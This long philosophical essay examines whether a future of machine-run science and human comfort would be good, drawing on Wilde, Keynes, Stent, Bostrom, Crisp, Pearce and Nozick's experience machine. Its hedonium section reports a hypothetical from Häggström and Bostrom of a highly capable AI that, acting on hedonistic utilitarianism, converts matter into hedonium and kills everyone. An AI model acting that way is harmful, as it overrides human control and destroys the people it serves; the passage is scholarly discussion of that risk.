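# A future in which machines make the discoveries and people live in comfort

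## The scenario, its variants and its history

Essayists and novelists have long written about a society in which machines do all the research and production while people live in comfort or pleasure. Philosophers took up the subject more recently. In this scenario, machines choose the research questions, do the work and check the results, an arrangement known as automated science. They also produce the food, houses, medicine and everything else that people use. People don't need to contribute to either the research or the production, and they live contentedly on what the machines provide. Writers disagree about whether such lives would be good for the people living them.

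Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, outlined the whole scenario in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), under the heading "Really Great Bread and Circuses". He expected AI to speed up science and robots to do every job better than people. Food, music, comedy and trashy television would all improve. He thought the deepest entertainment would be following the rapid discoveries of AI scientists. But he hoped people would also use AI to find out why the universe exists, and he called the pursuit of pleasure alone a "hedonistic dead end".

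Some parts of this scenario could happen without the others. Machines might take over production and leave research to people. They might take over both and leave most people poor, which is why Hibbard made the end of poverty depend on politics. People living in comfort could also still garden, argue or learn the cello.

### Kinds of comfort

In the mildest variant, people live comfortably in the real world. They have houses, meals, friends and free time, much as a well-off pensioner does now, and their enjoyment comes from things they actually do and see.

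In another variant, people get pleasure from drugs or direct stimulation of the brain. Producing pleasure this way, without the activities that normally cause it, is called wireheading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), said that people are too quick to dismiss this prospect and might change their minds if they could try it. He also described a richer form, in which people take pleasure in something worth their attention, such as beauty or a truth they have understood.

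People might also live in a simulation, where a computer supplies the scenery, the events and perhaps the other people. Hibbard imagined viewers becoming characters in a film or television show, and expected them to find it very addictive. The best-known philosophical case is the experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that gives a person any experiences they choose while they float in a tank. One of the main points in dispute is whether it matters that a person in a simulation can feel they are climbing a mountain when there is no mountain.

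A person may choose any of these lives or have one imposed on them, and the imposition need not be harsh. Oscar Wilde, the Irish playwright, thought kind authority more demoralising than cruel authority, because cruelty at least provokes revolt. Under kind rulers who hand out prizes, he wrote in *The Soul of Man* (1891), people go through life in "a sort of coarse comfort, like petted animals", without noticing that their thoughts and standards belong to others. Aldous Huxley based his novel *Brave New World* on a similar fear. Some cases fall between choice and imposition. A child who grows up in comfort and never meets anyone who lives differently has not been forced into that life, but has not chosen it over others either.

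### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Much of the disagreement about the scenario stems from three theories of well-being, or what makes a life good for the person living it. Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for that person. According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. In an objective-list theory, several things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person enjoys them.

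In this scenario, a woman of eighty has lived in a comfortable house with pleasant company. She has never needed to do anything, and she is content.

A hedonist judges a life by its pleasure minus its pain, and would probably call a comfortable life in this future good. Its idleness would not in itself count against it. But contentment can be a mild feeling, and a hedonist might rate a more turbulent life higher if it held more pleasure on balance, or a life of expert brain stimulation higher than either.

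According to desire theorists, how well life goes for a person in this future depends on what she wants. If she wants quiet days and good company, she has them. But if she has always wanted other people to depend on her, her life has gone worse in that respect, however cheerful she is, because a desire is satisfied only when the thing wanted actually comes about. Her wants may also be modest because she has never seen anything else to want. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires she would have if she knew the alternatives well, and on that version her present contentment is little evidence that her life is going well.

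An objective-list theorist would credit her with friendship and perhaps knowledge, and would then look for achievement, meaning a valued result that a person brings about through difficult and competent effort. She may have achieved something, since someone who never *needed* to do anything may still have mastered the cello. If she did nothing difficult, the theorist would say that her life lacked achievement. How bad that is depends on how much achievement weighs against the rest of the list, and objective-list theorists disagree about the weights.

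Now suppose that the house and her companions had been simulated all along, without her knowledge. The hedonist would judge her life to be just as good as before. The desire theorist would judge it worse if she wanted real friends. The objective-list theorist would no longer count the friendships, or much of what she believed she knew, among the goods in her life.

### Wilde, Keynes and Stent

Wilde's essay contains an early version of the scenario, except that people still make the discoveries. He wanted machines to take over all dull and unpleasant labour, such as mining coal, stoking steamers, cleaning streets and running messages on wet days. People would enjoy "cultivated leisure", which he considered the proper aim of human life, or make beautiful things, or contemplate the world with delight. He expected scientists, once free of charitable duties among the poor, to use their leisure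 to devise marvellous things for their own joy and everyone else's. He also saw that the machines alone would not bring this about. When one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred, he wrote, the five hundred go hungry, so he wanted everybody to own the machines.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in the advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a hundred years, provided that there were no important wars and no important growth in population. The "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, would then be solved or nearly so. Keynes calculated that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1 per cent a year.

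Readers remember the essay for its fifteen-hour week, but this was a smaller part of it than its fame suggests. Keynes thought that habit would leave most people wanting some work for a long time, and he proposed three-hour shifts to share out what little remained. That would only put off what he called mankind's "permanent problem", how to use freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He dreaded this prospect. His evidence was the idle rich of his day, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at it, and the well-to-do wives whose nervous breakdowns he blamed on the loss of their traditional tasks. That is one man's impression of a small and unusual class, and Keynes himself felt sure that later generations would do better with a little practice.

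People gained the income Keynes predicted but little of the leisure. According to a Project Syndicate commentary, developed countries were about as rich as he had expected, but people in work still averaged 40 hours a week, with no fall since the early 1980s. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom guessed that people work perhaps a quarter less than they did when Keynes wrote, and have taken most of the gain as consumption. Much of that consumption goes on positional goods, which people buy to have more than their neighbours. Keynes had allowed that such wants might be insatiable, but he seems to have underrated how much they would govern behaviour.

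Keynes's forecast depended on people choosing leisure, but full automation would not. In Bostrom's example, two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world can never both be satisfied, however rich the world becomes. But if AI does everything better and more cheaply, unsatisfied people cannot get more by working, because hardly anyone will pay for their work. Bostrom expects close to full unemployment if AI succeeds.

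Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, arrived at a leisured future by different reasoning. In *The Coming of the Golden Age*, published in November 1969 when the hippie movement was flourishing nearby, he argued that progress in the sciences and the arts was about to end. Dickerson and Delbruck set out two separate lines of argument in their reviews of the book.

One argument concerns the subject matter of each field. Stent thought chemistry and biology had few deep problems left, or soon would have. Physics has no natural end, but its experiments become too expensive or too difficult, and it grows less clear what physicists are ultimately trying to find out. Mathematics is open-ended too, but evolution may not have equipped the human brain for what is still to come. Composers and painters had spent centuries loosening the rules of their crafts and had almost none left to loosen.

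Stent's other argument is that economic insecurity breeds a drive to master the outside world, which he called the will to power, and that parents pass this drive on in bringing up their children. Success brings security, which weakens the drive, so progress removes its own cause. He expected the result to be a society like Polynesia as he imagined it, free from toil and grief, with much of what Delbrück's review calls "synthetic happiness". A few people with the old drive would keep the economy running for everyone else. Stent expected direct control of the brain's pleasure centres to help, so his Golden Age includes wireheading as well as ordinary ease.

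Max Delbrück, the Caltech biologist in whose research group Stent had once worked, called it "a bold and important book". Kirkus Reviews found the arguments provocative but not conclusive. Richard Dickerson, a chemist at Caltech, was much more critical. He pointed out that Stent had biology and chemistry ending because their subject matter is finite, but physics ending because its subject matter is infinite. He also offered the counterexample of the people who took up farming around 9000 BC, who likewise gained a surplus and some relief from the daily struggle. A few may well have spent the time idly, but most did not. The surplus supported full-time artisans, whose work led to cities and writing. Dickerson thought that natural selection had favoured curiosity, and that security would free people to follow it.

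The farming example is a stronger objection to Stent than to the machine scenario. The artisans of the first towns made things that farmers wanted and would trade food for. If machines made everything better than people could, a curious person with free time would have no such customers.

Stent's scenario also differs from automated science in how much it leaves to discover. In his Golden Age discovery stops, because the deep problems have run out or lie beyond human reach, or because few people care to pursue them. Under automated science discovery continues, possibly much faster, without needing people. A curious person, who would have little new to learn in Stent's world, may then have more to learn than anyone before, though machines will have found all of it. Some of Stent's limits would also shift, since his doubt about future mathematics rested on the weaknesses of human brains, which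 a machine need not share. His argument about motive would still apply, because if security weakens the drive to inquire, it does so whether or not anything remains to find.

According to Salon (1996), reading Stent's book led the science writer John Horgan toward writing *The End of Science*. Reason found an echo of Stent's "new Polynesia" in Horgan's forecast.

### Bostrom's ladder

The fullest recent treatment is Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that the development of advanced AI goes well and then considers what people would live for. Bostrom orders imagined utopias by how much they change. According to Smith's blog for the *Times of Israel*, the lowest level consists of utopias with better government and culture, such as feminist or Marxist ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes these as societies that still have problems but handle them better. For example, goods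 are still scarce, but the government shares them out fairly.

A post-scarcity society has material abundance. In a post-work society, machines have also taken over virtually all paid labour. In a post-instrumental society, human effort serves no practical purpose at all. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, however, merges the first two conditions, using "post-scarcity" for a world in which technology does all economically valuable work at almost no cost.

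Bostrom's last step is a "plastic" world, where people can alter human nature itself. According to Arena's *a solved world*, they could change their bodies, emotions, mental abilities and desires with a thought or a pill.

The upper rungs bring two kinds of redundancy, which Bostrom calls "shallow" and "deep", according to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*. Shallow redundancy is the loss of jobs, as machines do everything that people now do for pay. Chace, another reviewer, takes some possible exceptions from the book. Until conscious machines arrive, customers might insist on a worker who is conscious or one who has moral status. Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem. His answer is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts.

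Deep redundancy extends to the things people do for themselves. Someone who exercises to stay fit loses that reason once tiny robots can condition the body during sleep, and someone who studies to know a language no longer needs to once a machine can edit the knowledge into the brain. Even parenting comes into question if an artificial nanny would raise the child better. On this analysis, many activities that people call valuable in themselves appeal to them in good part because they are useful. Bostrom is nonetheless optimistic about life under these conditions and offers a five-part defence of it.

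The basic scenario involves only shallow redundancy, extended from paid work to science. Machines can do all the research and production while people must still practise the piano to play it. Wireheading and convincing simulation need some of the technology of the higher rungs, but neither requires that all human effort be pointless. An argument that succeeds against a post-instrumental life may therefore not apply to a life of ordinary comfort.

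Plasticity is a problem for theories of well-being. Chace retells Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his mind to take intense joy in carving perfect chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but Bostrom holds that his life is still boring. A hedonist has to count all of Peer's joy as well-being. Desire theory has an odder problem, because people who can rewrite their desires can satisfy them all by wanting only what they already have.

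Hammerton expects many readers to consider all this a low priority for now. Bostrom replies that people may soon have to decide what kind of future to build, and that extreme cases work like a "philosophical particle accelerator", separating values that are mixed together in ordinary life. For example, as long as exercise is the only way to get fit, nobody has to decide whether they value the exercise itself or the fitness.

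Chace doubts the premise of Bostrom's "solved world", which he takes to be one where all significant scientific problems have been resolved. Discovery ends there much as it does in Stent, but later and with machines completing the work. Chace finds this implausible because every solution so far has uncovered new problems, though he admits that the past is a weak guide to so distant a future. This report's scenario requires only that machines do the science, whether or not it is ever finished. If Chace is right, they would go on producing discoveries for people to follow.

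## The case that a life of pleasure and comfort would be good

The hedonist argument for the scenario has two premises. The first is hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter to well-being. On this view, when a machine makes a discovery that a person might have made, people are worse off only if their lives feel worse as a result. The second premise is that people living in comfort would have more pleasure, or less pain, than people have now. If both premises are true, the scenario is better for people than the present.

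Hedonism alone can't establish the second premise, which is a prediction about how people would feel. Scientists enjoy pursuing discoveries, and many other people enjoy being needed, so they could lose real pleasure if their work ended. A hedonist counts that loss in full and weighs it against the illness, drudgery and money worries that the machines would remove. Quiet enjoyments also count as pleasure, a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses for all pleasant feeling, from contentment to ecstasy.

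### Two lives in numbers

Suppose we could rate each year of a life from −10 to 10, where 0 is a year that feels neither good nor bad on balance. A researcher lives for 80 years at an average of 3, with a few months of elation and many failed experiments. Her total is 3 × 80 = 240. A man in the scenario lives for 80 years at an average of 4, for a total of 320, so a hedonist would say his life went better. The researcher's total includes her pleasure in making discoveries, but not the discoveries themselves. Any resulting cures add to the patients' totals, and in the scenario machines provide the cures.

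The comfortable life doesn't always have the higher total. If the man's contentment is mild and averages 2.5, his 80 years add up to only 200, and he would have to live to 96 to match the researcher. If better medicine kept him alive to 120, he would reach 300 and exceed her total without ever having felt as good as she did on average.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale like this. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the philosopher Roger Crisp suggested a way to build one. The unit would be a minute of experience that the person prefers to having no experience, with a number for how strong that preference is. Researchers would repeatedly ask people how they feel at that moment, because people's ratings of their lives as a whole are unreliable. Crisp admitted that the questions might interrupt the enjoyment they were meant to measure.

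### Crisp on achievement without pleasure

Crisp wrote when few philosophers accepted hedonism, and he claimed only that it was a reasonable view. His version adds that pleasant experience is good for people because it is pleasant, rather than because it satisfies a desire or perfects human nature. The theory is only about well-being, so a hedonist of this kind can believe that beauty or moral goodness has a value of its own. They could even regret the end of human science as a loss to the world while denying that it was bad for anybody.

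To test whether achievement is good for the achiever, Crisp imagined a woman, R, who, perhaps from a sense of duty, writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and runs her own life, but takes no pleasure in any of it. Crisp doubted that this life would be of any value to her, though it should be quite good for her if making discoveries is good for people in its own right.

An opponent can agree about R and still think that discovery matters. Discovery might benefit only those who enjoy it, but still give a happy scientist something that an equally happy idler lacks. Crisp, discussing the appreciation of beauty, replies that anything that adds value alongside enjoyment should be able to add some by itself. But his own account of pleasure doesn't meet that standard. In the same paper he treats a pleasure as an experience that the person wants to be having. Neither the experience nor the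 wanting is worth anything to her alone, yet the combination is good. Enjoyment and discovery might combine in the same way. R's case therefore supports the modest claim that joyless achievement does little for the achiever, but the defence of the scenario depends on the stronger claim that achievement adds nothing to a life that already has the joy.

Crisp also asked why it should matter who achieves something. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, care that a disease is cured and not who cured it, so he thought they should be wary of saying that finding the cure makes the finder's own life better. I don't think even a consequentialist has to accept this. A cure can be equally good for the patients whoever finds it, and finding it can still be good for the person who does.

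Crisp's point about perspective bears more directly on automated science. He wondered whether doing physics at Einstein's level would seem so valuable if everyone were about as clever as Einstein, or if it were compared with the work of a being that knew everything. If research machines were far better than any physicist, people would face that comparison every day. If achievement matters less when others easily surpass it, people would lose less by giving it up. Enjoyment depends less on the comparison, since a swim can be just as pleasant when somebody else swims faster.

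Crisp later changed his mind about what pleasure is. In 2003 he thought that a good meal, a brisk walk and a piece of music have no feeling in common and are pleasures because the person wants each experience for how it feels. In the published article, *Hedonism reconsidered* (Crisp 2006), he instead defended the older view that enjoyment has a special "feeling tone". A reviewer of his later book (*Reasons and the Good*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) found this view attractive for pain, since stepping barefoot on a tack seems to hurt because of what the feeling is like, whatever one's attitude to it. But the reviewer also thought the theory had important problems.

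The choice between these accounts would matter in a society that could edit people's desires. The 2003 account implies that making someone want his present experiences more strongly improves his life, while the 2006 account implies that it does so only if the experiences come to feel better.

### Pearce's two kinds of bliss

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the philosopher David Pearce (1995) goes well beyond ordinary comfort, predicting that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will abolish suffering in all sentient life within about a thousand years. Animals evolved pain and discontent because these helped spread their genes, and they also evolved feedback mechanisms that lower their mood again after a success. Pearce wants to rewrite the genes responsible so that people's usual mood is far higher than anyone's today. Whether human brains could sustain this is a separate question from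 whether it would be good.

Pearce considers two ways of doing it. In one, "robot-serviced descendants" would feel the same ecstasy all the time, about nothing in particular. He calls this a legitimate choice but doesn't recommend it. In the other, which he prefers, people would have "information-sensitive gradients of well-being", as he puts it in a piece for Sentience Research. Their feelings would still rise and fall with events, and so could still guide what they do, but even the low points would be pleasant.

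Suppose that people's moods now range from −10 to 10, and that an engineered woman's range from 20 to 40. If she touches a hot stove and her mood drops from 35 to 22, she pulls her hand away because 22 feels much worse than 35, even though it is better than anything people feel today. Pearce himself compares such a life to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is pleasant throughout.

His main reason for preferring gradients is practical. In an essay excerpted in Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation*, he argues that constant reward is incompatible with intelligence and critical insight, because a mind needs to register that some things are going better than others. He adds that someone has to look after the world, and people in unvarying ecstasy couldn't.

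In this scenario, though, machines look after the world. In posts on his website, HedWeb (2026), Pearce writes that uniform well-being would mean giving up the signalling role of feelings, perhaps by "offloading everything onto insentient AI", which he considers more radical than his own proposal. A cautious hedonist could still prefer gradients, since people in constant ecstasy wouldn't notice if the machines began to neglect them. But if the machines were completely reliable, a strict hedonist would have to prefer a steady 40 to a life that moved between 20 and 40.

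Pearce suggests that uniform bliss does not appeal to most people because they expect to lose themselves in it and feel that the blissful matter "wouldn't be *me*". He doubts that this reaction is consistent, since people seldom complain of losing their sense of self in an orgasm that lasts too long.

People also often object by citing *Brave New World*, whose citizens take the drug soma, and the laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain. In HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism*, Pearce replies that these are two poor examples of many possibilities. Soma supports a static and loveless society, whereas the engineered moods he has in mind could make people more curious and affectionate. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks great pleasure must be stupid or selfish. But it doesn't answer the objection that great pleasure isn't enough, because Pearce makes the blissful life attractive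 partly by adding love and curiosity.

Pearce's moral theory also differs from the one behind the hedonist argument. He is a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness. In his 2026 posts he says he dwells on the blissful future partly because talking only about suffering depresses people and loses most of the audience. His moral argument therefore supports a life without pain more strongly than it supports a life with as much pleasure as possible.

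### Bostrom on looking at a future and living in it

Bostrom thinks that people judge imagined futures badly because they consider how interesting a future looks rather than how good it would be to live in. Most people who enjoy novels about war, plague and forbidden love are glad not to be living through those things themselves. A century of pleasant afternoons might satisfy the people living through it, even though it would make a dull novel.

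In Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia*, the reviewer complained that the book contained no stories set in its utopia, and doubted that he could write one whose characters outsiders would recognise as living happy and meaningful lives. He thought being able to write such a story was a fair test of Bostrom's vision, but Bostrom's argument implies that it only tests whether the utopia would make a good story.

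Bostrom also thinks that enjoyment lasts better than interest. A reader may exhaust Shakespeare after some decades, but a cup of tea on one's 200th birthday may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Intense pleasure needn't be shallow, either. The reviewer imagines someone walking through the woods at sunrise, feeling the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt on first glimpsing relativity. Since a society with the technology Bostrom describes could safely offer this to everyone, the reviewer treats perfect bliss as the worst that utopia could be.

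In a piece on HedWeb, Pearce looks for another kind of bias by imagining that humans meet an alien civilisation that already lives on gradients of lifelong bliss. He asks whether we would urge the aliens to give it up. If we wouldn't, he suspects that we are reluctant to live as they do mostly because we are attached to what we are used to.

These arguments remove some bad reasons for rejecting a comfortable life. They don't prove that pleasure is all that matters, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is. Someone can set aside how dull such a life is as a story, imagine living it, and still want Einstein's feeling of discovery to come with actual physics.

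### The oyster and the composer

The oldest surviving version of this worry is in Plato's dialogue the *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would accept a whole life of the greatest pleasures, and Protarchus says that he would need nothing else. Socrates then points out that without intelligence, memory, knowledge and true belief, Protarchus wouldn't know that he was enjoying himself, and couldn't remember past enjoyment or look forward to more. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster or some other shellfish, and Protarchus has no answer. Socrates also rejects a life of thought without pleasure, and they settle on a mixture of the two.

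A hedonist can agree that most people would hate to lose their minds in this way, because so much human pleasure comes through memory, expectation and understanding. But the hedonist then values thought as a source of pleasure, and if the oyster really felt as much pleasure as the thinker, moment by moment, would have to say that its life was as good. The passage is therefore a problem for a life of uniform bliss, but hardly one for a life of ordinary comfort. A retired couple planning a trip to the sea are thinking, remembering and looking forward, even if a machine has discovered everything there is to know about the sea.

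In Crisp's own oyster story, a soul in heaven must choose between two lives on Earth. One is that of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and good company, and die at 77. The other is that of an oyster, whose only pleasure is mild, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but the angel in charge will make this life as long as the soul likes. If Haydn's years average 8 on the earlier scale, his total is 616. An oyster that averages 0.1 reaches the same total after 6,160 years. Simple addition favours any oyster life longer than that, but most people would still choose Haydn's.

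John Stuart Mill offered an answer in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and that the people who can judge the quality of two pleasures are those who know both well. If nearly all of them prefer one, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Haydn's pleasures would then be higher than the oyster's, and a longer life for the oyster wouldn't make up the difference.

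Critics have long thought that Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures leaves him with a dilemma. If higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, they differ from lower ones only in amount, and enough warm baths will outweigh them. If they are better because they are nobler, something other than pleasure makes a life go well, and Mill has given up hedonism.

Crisp thinks a hedonist can avoid this problem by looking at how people explain their enjoyments. His example is a woman who has drunk an ice-cold lemonade on a hot day and just finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She says that no amount of lemonade could give her as much enjoyment as the novel, because of its wit, syntax and characters. Those qualities explain why she enjoys the book so much, but on Crisp's account only the enjoyment makes her life better.

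If the novel is worth 100 units and each glass of lemonade adds 0.01, then 10,000 glasses are worth as much as the novel. Crisp could say that later glasses would give less pleasure, which is surely true of lemonade. But the oyster's pleasure never fades, so he must hold that no amount of some lower enjoyments can be worth as much as a higher one. A hedonist who holds this can no longer compare every pair of lives by multiplying average pleasure by years, which the simple case for the scenario relied on.

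Higher pleasures don't clearly count against the scenario either. People with nothing they need to do would have more time to read Jane Austen. But Mill ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who had experienced both, and those people might prefer making an original discovery to any amount of reading and good company. If they did, even a hedonist would have reason to keep some research for people, although once science was automated there might soon be nobody left who could make the comparison.

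The angel could also make the soul want the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than it could ever want Haydn's. In 2003 Crisp accepted that the oyster's life would then be better for that soul than Haydn's. He thought most people resist this conclusion partly because they strongly prefer a life like Haydn's, and partly because they believe creativity is valuable in itself. The first explanation has some force, because we judge the case with our present desires. The second is only a description of what non-hedonists believe, and the hedonist still has to show that they are mistaken.

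### Hedonium

Many hedonists also accept hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it. This view gives no preference to human minds. Most of the matter in a human body goes to bones, muscles and digestion, and most of the brain's activity isn't pleasant. If a 70-kilogram woman produces 3 units of pleasure a second, and each kilogram of an engineered material could produce the same amount, 70 kilograms of the material would produce 70 times as much pleasure as she does.

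The best such material is usually called hedonium. Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defines it as the arrangement of matter that gives the most pleasure per kilogram per second. He takes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) the case of a very capable AI that acts on hedonistic utilitarianism. The AI would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into hedonium, and it would kill everyone in the process because human brains are a poor use of matter by this measure.

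According to Häggström, an AI would do this of its own accord only if there were an objective moral truth, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and learning it compelled the agent to act on it. He is highly sceptical that such a truth exists. If hedonistic utilitarianism is objectively true but doesn't compel machines to obey it, people could still choose the AI's values. They would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

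Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we convert almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium and keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. That would leave about a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure. Häggström calls the proposal "astonishing". A strict utilitarian would still count the preserve as a sacrifice, because its matter could produce more pleasure as hedonium, but the loss would be only about one part in a hundred billion.

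Pearce reaches nearly the same compromise, but calls the material "utilitronium". He thinks classical utilitarians, who count happiness as well as suffering, seem committed to sending out probes at close to the speed of light to convert everything within reach. He would leave an island of minds living on gradients of bliss, and expects its inhabitants not to care what happens to distant rock. Most people today, he says, wouldn't mind if a stone on the far side of the Moon became utilitronium.

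A hedonist about well-being doesn't have to accept any of this, because one can believe that only pleasure makes a life go better without believing that we must create as much pleasure as possible. Pearce's negative utilitarian has no duty to make hedonium, because their duties end once suffering does. But a hedonist who supports the scenario *because* it increases total pleasure will find it harder to reject hedonium. By that standard, people in comfortable houses are a wasteful use of matter, and the reason for preferring them to today's scientists is also a reason for preferring hedonium to them.

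### If the machines can feel

The totals would also change if the research machines had feelings. Suppose ten billion people live at an average of 3, while a trillion machines do the science at an average of −0.1, a faint but constant discomfort. Each year the people would add 30 billion units of happiness and the machines would subtract 100 billion. A hedonistic utilitarian would have to call the year bad overall, even if every person were better off than anyone is today. If the machines averaged +0.1 instead, they would add more than three times as much happiness as the people.

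In the optimistic case, machines that took over science would enjoy making discoveries, as scientists do now. A hedonist has no reason to regret in itself that machines would have this pleasure instead of people. Under hedonism, a machine's pleasure in a proof is worth exactly as much as a mathematician's equally strong pleasure, and machines might be much easier to please.

Pearce thinks that this won't arise with present kinds of computer. He holds that a mind must bind its many small experiences into one, that animal brains do this by quantum effects, and that digital machines can't. He calls them "zombies", however intelligent they become. If he is right, only the people count and the earlier sums don't change. But his account of binding is a tentative prediction, and he concedes that it looks crazy, because in a warm brain the quantum states it relies on last less than a femtosecond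 (a millionth of a billionth of a second). To judge whether the scenario is good overall, a hedonist would need a better-supported answer about what the machines feel.

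## The experience machine and the case that pleasure is not enough

The hedonist case for the scenario fails if anything besides pleasure and the absence of pain makes a life better for the person living it. Philosophers who reject hedonism have often argued from an imagined device that supplies pleasure without its normal causes.

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian utilitarian, described such a device in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with his opponent Bernard Williams. He imagined a man with electrodes in his skull who could press a switch to feel the pleasures of eating, drinking or sex. Smart asked whether ethics should aim at a world of automatic factories, a few hours' work a week, good health and long sessions at the switch. He was sympathetic to hedonism but didn't want to say yes. He explained his reluctance by arguing that when we call someone happy, we partly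 report that he is contented and partly approve of the way he is contented. Most people don't approve of the man at the switch, so they hesitate to call him happy. If Smart is right, their hesitation reflects their own attitudes, and the man's life may still be going well for him.

*In Defense of Happiness*, by the philosopher Matthew Silverstein (2000), quotes a later remark by Smart. Smart said such objections reminded him of John Stuart Mill's depression, when Mill wondered what point life would have if utilitarians ever achieved everything they wanted.

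### Nozick's three machines

A hedonist who dislikes Smart's picture can say the man at the switch is missing richer pleasures, such as friendship or a good novel. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, ruled out that reply by imagining a device that provides those too. Neuropsychologists stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while her body floats in a tank. She chooses her next two years from a large library of other people's experiences, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the following two. While inside, she thinks it is all really happening. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

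In a second version, from *The Examined Life* (1989), a person enters the machine for the rest of her life and can set it to surprise her. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines. Nozick wanted to know whether a life inside would be the best life possible, not whether people should try the machine for an afternoon or whether it would be better than torture.

Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, and often want the experience only because they want to do the thing. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thought there was no answer to whether someone who has spent a long time in the machine's tank is brave, kind or witty, so he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines people to a world that other people have made, when many hope for contact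 with something deeper. Nozick thought this hope helped to explain the bitter arguments over psychoactive drugs, which some people see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

Nozick then imagined other machines that would supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, as long as they remained themselves. A timid man could become brave before he entered the tank. He thought people would still not transform themselves and then plug in, so something must matter besides their experiences and character.

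Perhaps people want to make a difference to the world. To meet that want, Nozick imagined a result machine, which would produce any result the person would have produced and add their share to any joint effort. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine* connects this machine to the tank, so that it brings about the results of whatever people experience themselves doing. If a woman in the tank seems to build a bridge, a bridge goes up outside. Nozick himself left the details open. He was most disturbed that these machines would live people's lives for them, and he suggested that we may want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality".

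### The argument against hedonism

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reduces Nozick's argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The second premise relies on the machine giving more pleasure than any life outside it. Suppose a woman would average 3 on the invented scale from the last section over 80 years outside the machine, and 8 over the same period inside. Her totals would be 240 and 640, so a hedonist would have to recommend the machine.

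Some hedonists deny this. Bramble describes a theory by Fred Feldman, called truth-adjusted hedonism, in which a pleasure adds more to well-being if the person is pleased about something true. But the woman would be better off outside only if pleasures based on illusion counted for less than three-eighths of their full value. If they count for half, her 640 becomes 320, which is still more than 240. Critics also doubt that the theory is hedonism, since it allows two pleasures that feel exactly alike to differ in value.

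Bramble considers another reply, that the machine couldn't supply the full pleasures of love because its simulated people would lack the subtle expressions of real ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that this contradicts the thought experiment, in which Nozick tells us to imagine a machine that can reproduce those pleasures. Bramble also notes that the reply works only if the missing pleasures are worth more than all the extra ones the machine could offer.

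### What people want and what is good for them

Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Silverstein thinks Nozick reached it by using "matters" in two senses. If people refuse to plug in, something besides their experiences matters to them, in the sense that they care about it. But it doesn't follow that this thing matters in the sense of being good for them.

Nozick's supporters need some link between wants and well-being, and Silverstein tries several. Well-being can't just be getting what one wants, because people often get what they most wanted and are no better off. Wants that nearly everyone shares may not be good evidence of well-being either, since nearly everyone wants to be rich and some people live well without money. A defender might answer that people want money only for what it buys, and that we should look at what nearly everyone wants for its own sake.

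Silverstein objects to this last proposal by imagining that tobacco companies have added a chemical to cigarettes that makes smoking psychologically irresistible. Soon most people crave cigarettes for their own sake. They get no enjoyment from smoking, neglect everything else, and refuse a cure when offered one. If nearly universal wants showed what was good for people, smoking would be the only good thing in their lives.

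The example of the smokers shows that even deep and widely shared wants can be mistaken, but Silverstein needs a further argument to show that the want for real friends is one of them.

In *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-Being*, Jason Kawall imagines a choice between two real lives. You could have an extremely happy and productive life that would also make other people happier, but only if you left your home, family and friends and never saw them again. Most people would refuse. Refusing the experience machine therefore need not reveal a special concern with reality, since people also turn down happier lives that are real.

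Bramble replies that Nozick never meant to infer what is good for people from what they would choose. In 1989 Nozick wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. Bramble reads the question of whether we would plug in as only a way to help us see that plugging in wouldn't be best for us. On this reading, the argument avoids Silverstein's first objection, but its first premise then depends on readers simply finding it obvious.

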